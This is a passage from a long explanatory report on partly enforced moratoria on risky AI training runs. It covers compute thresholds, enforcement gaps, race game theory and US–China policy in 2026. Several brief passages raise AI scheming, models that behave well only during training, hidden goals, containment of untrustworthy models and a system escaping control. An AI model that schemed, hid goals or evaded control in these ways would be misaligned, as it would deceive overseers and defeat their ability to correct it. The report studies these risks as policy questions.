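# Partly enforced moratoria on risky AI training runs: what they do to safety research and to competition

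## What a partly enforced moratorium is

A moratorium on AI training runs bans or halts the building of certain AI systems, usually temporarily. It is partly enforced when the rules leave out some developers, places or activities, or when someone breaks the rules unnoticed. No government can bind every developer in the world, so any moratorium in the near future would probably have such gaps.

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether a partly enforced moratorium would help. It would give researchers more time to learn how to make powerful systems safe. It would also give developers who escape it, some of whom may be less careful, a chance to catch up with those who stopped.

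### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Chips run the network on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with batch after batch for weeks or months. This first stage, pretraining, yields a model that can continue a piece of text. In later stages, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

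All of this takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure a training run's compute in elementary arithmetic operations, and commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used some 16,000 specialised chips for the run.

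Regulators like this number for practical reasons. A developer knows it before the run begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A very large run is also fairly hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. And models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties, such as risk testing and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law forbids runs above its threshold, but a moratorium could forbid runs above a similar one. The threshold would need regular revision, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

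A moratorium can also define "risky" by measured capability instead of size. A video generator could cross a compute threshold while posing little danger of the kind a moratorium is meant to prevent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. (The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones.) It suggests tracking capability with a combined index of test scores and keeping some of the tests private, so that companies cannot train their models to the test. Capability is closer than size to what people fear, but it can be measured only once there is a model to test.

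A third meaning of "risky" concerns using AI to build AI. If AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, progress may become too fast for anyone to check, and a flawed system could pass on its flaws. One proposal from Lifland and colleagues would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. That rule would ban a modest training run designed by the newest model but allow a much larger one designed by people.

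### Where the gaps can be

The most discussed gap is geographical. A US law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with domestic rules and widening them into an international agreement later. They argue that American rules would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

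A rule can also cover only some companies within a country. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported on a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, whose main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Those duties concern publishing safety plans, not halting training, but a moratorium with the same cut-off would miss a start-up that had raised billions from investors and had not yet sold much.

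A compute threshold leaves smaller training runs unrestricted. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations would allow even a hundred runs the size of Llama 3.1's.

Some halts apply to a single stage of development. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A company that delays pretraining can still improve the models it already has. Other rules apply just before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Such a review does not stop a company from training a model and using it internally.

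Secret violation is harder to illustrate, because successful cases stay secret. The nearest current example concerns US export controls on AI chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Chips that regulators have no record of could power training that regulators don't know about. Developers who obey a moratorium can plan around a legal exemption because it is public, but they may not learn of a secret run until its results appear.

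Finally, a moratorium can rest on a promise with no penalty for breaking it. No company has made such a promise about training in general, but six companies made a similar one about audits in the White House Accord of September 2026. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and their pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

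### Unbound developers and less careful ones

Whether a moratorium binds a developer is separate from how careful that developer is, though discussions of these gaps often confuse the two. A developer is unbound if the moratorium does not in fact restrain it. It is less careful if its systems carry more risk at the same level of capability because it does less safety work. A cautious laboratory in a country that stayed out of the agreement is unbound, but the world may be no worse off if it reaches a dangerous capability first than if a bound developer does. The agreement may also bind a reckless company, and stopping that company is a clear gain.

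The harm that critics of partial moratoria fear can occur only if a developer is not bound by the moratorium, is less careful than those who are, and is close enough to the frontier to overtake them during the halt. A careless group that is five years behind will not overtake anyone in six months.

Whether a follower can overtake a leader during a moratorium depends on the lead and the catch-up time. The lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Suppose a Chinese company's best model today matches what an American company had eight months ago, so the lead is eight months. With far less compute, the Chinese company might need two years to catch up. If it can reuse published methods or train its model on the American model's outputs (a technique called distillation), it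 might need only four months. A six-month moratorium on the American company would leave the Chinese company well behind in the first case and let it overtake in the second, even though the lead was eight months in both.

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a possible rule requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. At 1% a month, the total risk over two years would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. If safety research cut the hazard to 0.5%, the total would be about 11%. Nobody can measure this rate directly, so any figure for it is a judgment.

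### The two effects

A partly enforced moratorium therefore has two main effects on risk. It gives safety researchers more time before the next, more dangerous systems arrive, which should make those systems less hazardous. It also changes who is likely to build them first.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between giving a careful developer more time and letting a less careful one get ahead. The careful developer's first very powerful system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the less careful developer's would carry 20%. Without a moratorium, the less careful developer has a 10% chance of building one first, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. If a moratorium binds only the careful developer, and its researchers use the extra time to reduce its risk to 8%, the overall risk falls as long as the less careful developer's chance of being first stays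 below 25%. If the extra time reduces the careful developer's risk only to 9.5%, that chance must stay below about 14%.

So a small change in how useful the time is can decide whether the moratorium was a good idea. This calculation leaves a lot out. If the researchers publish what they learn and the less careful developer uses it, the 20% falls as well, and the moratorium can still be worthwhile with a bigger shift in who comes first. If the less careful developer races harder because it now sees a chance of winning, the 20% rises.

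### From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 employees' letter

The public argument about pausing dates largely from 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. On that day the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

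No major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. The letter also did not explain how to tell whether a system still in training was "more powerful than GPT-4".

Governments took an interest for a while. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a period when OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models and world governments met for an AI Safety Summit. It contrasts this with a later period when the US federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and international meetings moved on to investment and adoption. In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute made a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly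 supports it.

Employees of the leading AI developers published the next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. An early version carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

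They asked for much less than the 2023 signatories had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a halt, name a date or propose a threshold. They appealed to the government because of competition, writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment, urging laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

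The letter's signatories want the option of slowing everyone at the frontier. Their complaint about competitive pressure is also the main argument against binding only some developers, so the letter does not support a partial moratorium. The letter does show that many of the people a moratorium would restrain think one might become necessary.

### What is in force in December 2026

There is no general moratorium on training runs. The US government's review of new models concerns their release and is formally voluntary. The June order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review may be stricter in practice. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing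 AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers.

Hashim and colleagues compare three serious proposals before Congress, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

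| Proposal | Main difference | Direct limit on the pace of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before an advanced model's release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; liability for unintended actions by models | Yes, if the regulator chooses to set one |

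Only the SAFE AI Act comes near a moratorium. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders. Like any American statute, it would not close the geographical gap.

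Whether that gap can close depends mostly on the United States and China, whose talks have so far not covered training. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a new dialogue should also let them exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

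After returning home, Bessent reported one point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably still have tariffs to settle, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

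## The case that a moratorium with gaps is still worth having

Some people who fear powerful AI think the United States should stop first and use the halt to get an agreement with China, rather than wait for one. The AI Futures Project took this position on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show the Chinese government that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would start again only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless of what anyone else did. Even then, the developers would go as slowly as they could without losing, while looking for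 ways to slow China down.

A halt to all research and development would go much further than Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a simple way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute to run existing models for customers. They see this as a stopgap until regulators have rules under which training can resume.

The plan depends on an estimate of how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, even if AI systems speed up the safety research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. If so, the United States cannot get enough time on its own, and its lead is more useful for bargaining. Someone who thinks a year of careful work would be enough should prefer to keep the lead and use it for safety work at the end.

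Amodei is closer to that second view. In the essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and because AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A week later, Amodei said the United States should pause only if China does too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei put the chances of that at "very low" but thought it worth trying. So both sides want an agreement but disagree about whether to stop before there is one.

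### How a halt in one country slows the others

One objection is that China would use the halt to catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that followers make part of their progress by copying from the leaders, through distillation or theft, and that a halt would leave them nothing newer to copy.

The head of the campaign group PauseAI US, speaking personally, has argued that even a pause by one country would make the world safer than no pause, because competitors would take longer to reach the same insights without American frontier research to imitate.

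An example with invented numbers shows how much a halt by the leader can slow progress, even if a follower continues. A Chinese developer is eight months behind the American leader and moves just as fast, but owes half its speed to learning from better American models. The leader halts for a year. The follower keeps its full speed for the first eight months, until it catches up. It then has only its own research to rely on, and makes two months' worth of progress in the remaining four. At the end of the year, the best AI in the world is two months more advanced than at the start, instead of the twelve it would have been without the halt, but the Chinese developer now has it.

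The borrowing argument therefore supports the claim that a halt delays dangerous AI much better than the claim that it preserves the lead. Critics of unilateral pauses accept that followers would slow down somewhat, but they expect the gap to close anyway, leaving the careful side with less room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous. How much of the followers' progress comes from borrowing is an empirical question, and the answer could change the example a good deal.

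### What racing does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) harms even the winner, so no country serves its own interests by racing. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. For much of the paper, they grant what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else.

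Proponents argue that racing reduces how much safety work is done before AI reaches any given capability level. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is in use for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers get half as much safety work out of it. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety and into making models more capable, which reduces the total further.

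Racing also makes some safety research less useful, because it makes it harder for developers to stop. A test that shows a planned model to be dangerous helps only if the developer can then decide not to build it. Audits that look for hidden goals are also of little use to a developer that can't stop, and so are methods of containing untrustworthy models that work only up to a certain level of capability.

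Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the main reply, which is that safety research itself depends on frontier AI. Better models are more like the future systems that could be dangerous, so researchers learn more from studying them, and the models can do some of the research. Suppose three successive generations of models produce 100, 200 and 400 units of safety work a month. If each is in use for six months, they produce 4,200 units in all. If each is in use for only three, they produce 2,100, so doubling the speed of development still halves the safety work. But six extra months with the first generation would add only 600 units, against 2,400 for six extra months with the third. If better models are this much more useful, an early pause misses out on most of the safety work that a later pause of the same length would add.

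Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety depends on more than technical research. Legislatures, treaty negotiators and the public also need time, and better models cannot speed them up very much. That supports going slower in general, but under a partial moratorium only the bound developers keep their models in use for longer. An unbound developer goes on replacing its models as before, and its systems become safer only if it learns of the others' safety work and uses it.

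### Whether holding back makes a rival hold back

Supporters of racing often think of the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this gets the payoffs wrong. Racing is worse than it looks because of the risk of catastrophe. Winning is also worth less than it looks, since the loser might steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. After adjusting for both, they arrive at these payoffs for a country choosing what to do (only the order of the numbers matters):

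| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

When its rival holds back, a country now gets the same payoff from racing as from holding back. But it gets the lowest payoff of all if it holds back while its rival races. Racing would therefore still be the better choice with these numbers if a country could not influence its rival.

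So the case depends on whether a country's restraint influences its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that restraint makes rivals substantially less likely to race, partly because racing persuades them that they must race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think any such rival exists. In 2025 they saw no real race under way, because governments were investing relatively little at the frontier, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In November 2026 Bessent advised that American laboratories keep their lead, which sounds more like a race.

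Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, is more hopeful about the payoffs. A 2026 essay in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* defends "capability restraint", meaning efforts to stop, slow or steer AI development when safety requires it. In the essay's two-country example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, but the eventual risk falls to 10% if neither rushes.

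Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, because 50% is better than 60%, but if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Each side does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave.

The illustration also shows how much trust a country would need, if only extinction counts and a country that rushes gets there first. If p is the chance that the rival rushes, holding back carries a risk of 60p + 10(1 − p) per cent, which is below 50% as long as p is below 80%. A country that cared a great deal about who won would need the rival to be less likely to rush than that. These numbers are chosen to show the logic and are not estimates.

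In a stag hunt, what each side expects of the other can decide the outcome. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will defect can cause it to defect, and that cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly a country shows it will do its part. This is why the AI Futures Project wants to pause before the talks. A government that idles its own leading companies gives up something valuable, which it doesn't do by making speeches about AI risk. China's leaders would then have some reason to think that it really feared the technology and wasn't just trying to hold them back.

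The other government might believe the offer is sincere and still refuse it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that does not take the risk seriously may rush regardless of what anyone else does. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Showing sincerity may help to start negotiations, but it doesn't settle who ends up ahead. Salib concludes that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Lifland would turn to slowing China only after talks had failed, whereas Salib wants the threat available during them. It may also be hard to decide when talks have failed, and each month of waiting uses up some of the lead.

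### Answers about the developers who escape

PauseAI, an international campaign group separate from PauseAI US, wants to halt development of the largest general-purpose models. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* addresses several fears about gaps in a moratorium.

One objection to a pause is that less safety-minded companies would catch up. PauseAI points out that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and accepts that their successors might care less. It says this would be a fair objection to a pause with a fixed end date, but the pause it proposes would last until developers could prove that they can build AI safely, so nobody should be building unsafe AI when it ends. This answers the objection for companies that catch up while obeying the pause, but not for a company that keeps training throughout.

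PauseAI relies on control of hardware to enforce a moratorium. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control much of the supply of advanced chips, and governments could track chip sales to find large projects. PauseAI expects that groups other than states, working in secret, would need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to gather enough resources.

Countries that stay out are harder to deal with. For them, PauseAI wants a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI argues that China might well sign, because a government that values control has more reason to fear AI it can't control. It also concedes that political compromise could produce something worse than no pause, such as a national pause that lets a worse actor reach AGI first, or an international pause without proper enforcement. PauseAI therefore may not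 support a moratorium with large gaps.

*RSPs are pauses done right* takes a more optimistic view of partial coverage within a country. It defends responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to hold back when their models become dangerous unless they have the right protections. It argues that if 80% of developers have made such commitments and the other 20% are going ahead without them, the obvious solution is to impose the commitments on the rest, which governments are very good at doing. This prediction assumes that the government acts in time and has authority over the 20%, which no government has over foreign developers. *We're not ready* describes the opposite outcome, in which rules have so many loopholes that they work on an honour system, people who worry about the risks leave AI development altogether, and those who worry less race ahead.

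How long a halt can last before projects outside it catch up depends a lot on how much compute they have. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a halted leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The compute needed might fall more slowly if a halt left researchers less compute for experiments, or faster if AI systems automated research.

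Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could limit compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody will build AI capable of ending the world. Those first years would also be the most valuable for safety research, which is a good reason to accept small gaps. By the same arithmetic, though, a country that stayed outside the agreement and had half the leader's compute would catch up in eight months.

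A careful developer can also hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", in Carlsmith's phrase, by spending its head start on safety, but this gives it only as much time as it was ahead. Or it can drop out of the race and publish safety research that everyone can use. The developers still racing would be as dangerous as before, except where they used that research.

### The costs that a supporter grants

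Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit its possible downsides. The biggest worry in the essay is concentrated power. Enforcing limits around the world might lead governments to merge AI development into a single project, or let one country use military superiority to police the rest. Ordinary domestic regulation worries Carlsmith much less, because a regulator can stop a company's project without controlling any powerful AI itself. But domestic regulation does add to another risk, which is that authoritarian states that don't restrain their developers could gain an advantage over democracies that do, and perhaps, in the worst case, permanent dominance.

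Waiting carries risks even if everybody stops. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year, and a living person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. So a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks safety research could reduce it that much each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

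In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and favored a shorter delay. He found that delaying for more than a few years would usually not be worthwhile, even if the initial danger from AI was very high. The result depends on how quickly the danger falls.

Both calculations imply that a halt should end once the drawbacks of another year would outweigh the reduction in danger. That is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's demand for proof of safety. Carlsmith thinks such absolute standards are a mistake, and would rather have governments keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks, including how quickly unapproved projects are catching up.

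## The case that a moratorium with gaps makes things worse

Opponents of a moratorium mostly accept that safety researchers could use more time. But they doubt that a moratorium with gaps would give researchers much more, and they expect the gaps to change who builds the most dangerous systems.

### Weaker test subjects and a sudden restart

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published one of the fullest arguments against a pause. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network.) The argument starts from how researchers make progress on alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. They train a model, watch it misbehave, change the training and try again. A pause on the letter's terms would have confined these experiments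 to models no stronger than GPT-4. The EleutherAI researcher thought developers could already align those models fairly well and so had little left to learn from them.

The EleutherAI researcher cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose models to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The EleutherAI researcher thought this work achieved very little and left behind some ideas that misled people.

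A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Most proposals did not restrict chip development, so better chips would accumulate during a long pause and developers could use them all at once when it ended. A jump is dangerous because researchers get fewer chances to find faults in one generation of models before a much stronger one arrives.

The EleutherAI researcher expected any real pause to leave out some countries, because each would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest more, hoping to get ahead while they could. Lawful developers would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety researchers would have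 to wait for officials to approve their experiments. As other countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, and a government under that pressure is more likely to lift it all at once, which would also make the sudden jump more likely.

Some of these premises have changed since 2023. A halt today would leave researchers with models that are far stronger than GPT-4 and can carry out long software and research projects on their own. Researchers can learn much more from testing these models, so a halt now would set back safety research less than one in 2023 would have. How much less depends on whether the most important problems appear only in models stronger than today's.

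The EleutherAI researcher also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, because each increase in compute yields less improvement than the one before. That assumption is harder to make now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If a sudden jump might happen even without a pause, a pause is responsible only for the risk it adds.

The argument also rested on optimism about alignment. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and the EleutherAI researcher thought training would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not raise a model's scores. Critics replied that scheming might grow out of skills that do raise scores, such as planning. They added that nobody could reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in training. Anyone who finds the critics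 more convincing has more reason to want the extra time.

The predictions about gaps don't depend on how strong GPT-4 was, and they have aged better than the rest.

### Who obeys and who leads

Many of those predictions assume that the developers who escape a moratorium are less careful than the ones who stop. This gives the selection argument, which critics rarely write out in full:

1. A moratorium with gaps slows the developers who obey it and leaves others free to continue.
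2. The developers who continue are less careful than those who stop.
3. At least one of them is close enough to the frontier to take the lead, or to become much more likely to take it.
4. The added danger from that change of leader is greater than the danger that the extra safety research removes.

Therefore the moratorium makes a catastrophe more likely.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that developers who obey a moratorium are more careful than those who don't. Obedience and care are most closely linked when the moratorium is voluntary. If two companies stop because they are worried and a third continues because it isn't, the third is probably less careful. An American law would bind reckless American companies too, so the argument would then depend on Chinese developers being less careful than the American ones they overtake. People who make the argument tend to assume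 this without showing it. Obedience and care are linked again when companies violate the law secretly, since a company willing to break the law is probably willing to take other risks.

Whether any rival is close enough to catch up depends on the length of the halt. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). An analysis of the two countries' strategies by the think tank Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind and describes Chinese laboratories as short of computing power. A two-year halt could easily erase a lead of that size.

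A change of leader still might not raise the total risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, with ruinous results for both countries. That figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner has paused, the risk is zero, but pausing makes winning less likely. In one region of the model, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader does best by pausing and the follower does best by racing. The selection argument describes this situation.

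The paper's formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race in which the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both countries raced. With fairly low uncertainty about the technology, racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 4.5. If only the leader pauses, its odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the follower's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. The follower will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader will pause anyway if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about as bad as winning would be good.

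The leader's pause more than triples the other side's chance of winning. But it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, because the leader still wins two times out of three and its system is now safe.

That result relies on two assumptions that favor a pause, namely that it removes all of the leader's risk and that the follower is no more dangerous than the leader would have been. Suppose instead that the odds stay the same, but pausing reduces the leader's risk only from 15% to 12% and the follower's risk is 25%. The total risk is then 16% if both race and 16.3% if the leader pauses alone. With these invented numbers, the selection argument is correct, but only by a small margin. It holds only if the extra time achieves little or the follower is much more dangerous than the leader.

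### The advantage to China

American officials who oppose a slowdown are mostly concerned with which country ends up more powerful, and less with which developer is more careful.

Soon after the 2023 letter, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) that a unilateral halt could erode democracies' advantages over China, and that good actors would need AI to block bad ones. It cited the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons despite a treaty against them. But because the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty, the example counts against a mutual agreement without inspections at least as much as against a unilateral halt.

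The institute returned to the argument in October 2025, after the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a line that Roussel and colleagues quote.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, opposed it in similar terms, arguing that China would not stop because the United States had, so a ban would give Beijing an advantage without removing the risks (ITIF 2026). The same statement describes many of the worst risks as speculative. Anyone who believes that would see little point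 in even a moratorium without gaps, so ITIF's argument is a weaker guide for people who do fear a catastrophe.

President Trump has been cautious about rules much milder than a moratorium. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on vetting powerful models because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump pulls back AI vetting order* (2026). The order he signed in June made the reviews voluntary.

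On 12 September, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead, "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but called losing the edge over China a national security threat.

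Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned in June that overregulation could cost the United States its lead. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He objected to the companies' requests for a government system for approving models and an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". His position seems unlikely to protect the lead, because a voluntary slowdown by two of the leading American developers would use up the same six to nine months and leave their less worried American competitors free to pass them.

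According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Amodei would pause only if China did too, and he wants any pause to be verifiable.

The Future of Life Institute, responding to an essay that urged the United States to race, argues much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do that nobody wins a race by building a system they can't control. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions whether China is running the race that Americans imagine, and warns that believing it is damages cooperation. China's national programmes do put much of their emphasis on using AI in factories, hospitals and government services. But Alibaba's plan suggests that at least one large Chinese company is aiming at superintelligence, and a company not bound by the moratorium could take the lead even without following a national plan.

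Roussel and colleagues reply that pausing is in each government's own interest if both think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. They see only limited room for such a pause at present, but expect that room to grow as governments take the danger more seriously.

### Scope and expiry

The gaps discussed so far come mostly from countries that stay out, but a moratorium can also have gaps because its drafters could not define clearly what it bans. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, asks what size of system a ban would cover, and how size would be measured and by whom. It also asks whether the ban would extend to research that lets people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. If the ban did not cover that research, developers would have good reason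 to move their effort into it.

Brookings expected companies and universities to certify their own compliance, because the government lacked the staff and technical means to check. It would be hard even to list who had to certify. Without a whistleblower, violations would be nearly impossible to detect, since data and computing power have far more lawful uses than uranium. This argument is more convincing for small projects than for the largest training runs, which governments might find by tracking chip sales, as PauseAI proposes.

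As a six-month moratorium neared its end, people would also disagree about whether to extend it, lift it, or replace it with different rules, so companies would not know whom to hire or what to invest in. PauseAI's proposed open-ended halt would avoid the argument over dates but raise the worry that it would never end.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, guessed that there was a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments might extend a temporary halt, as Germany did with a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011. Requiring proof of safety would make an extension likely, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard even in decades.

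### What closing the gaps would take

Barnett argues that over a long period, better enforcement of a moratorium could be worse than the gaps it closes. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country that undercuts the others on tax attracts so much money. Advanced AI could make a country far richer than low taxes can, so the temptation to break a ban would be greater.

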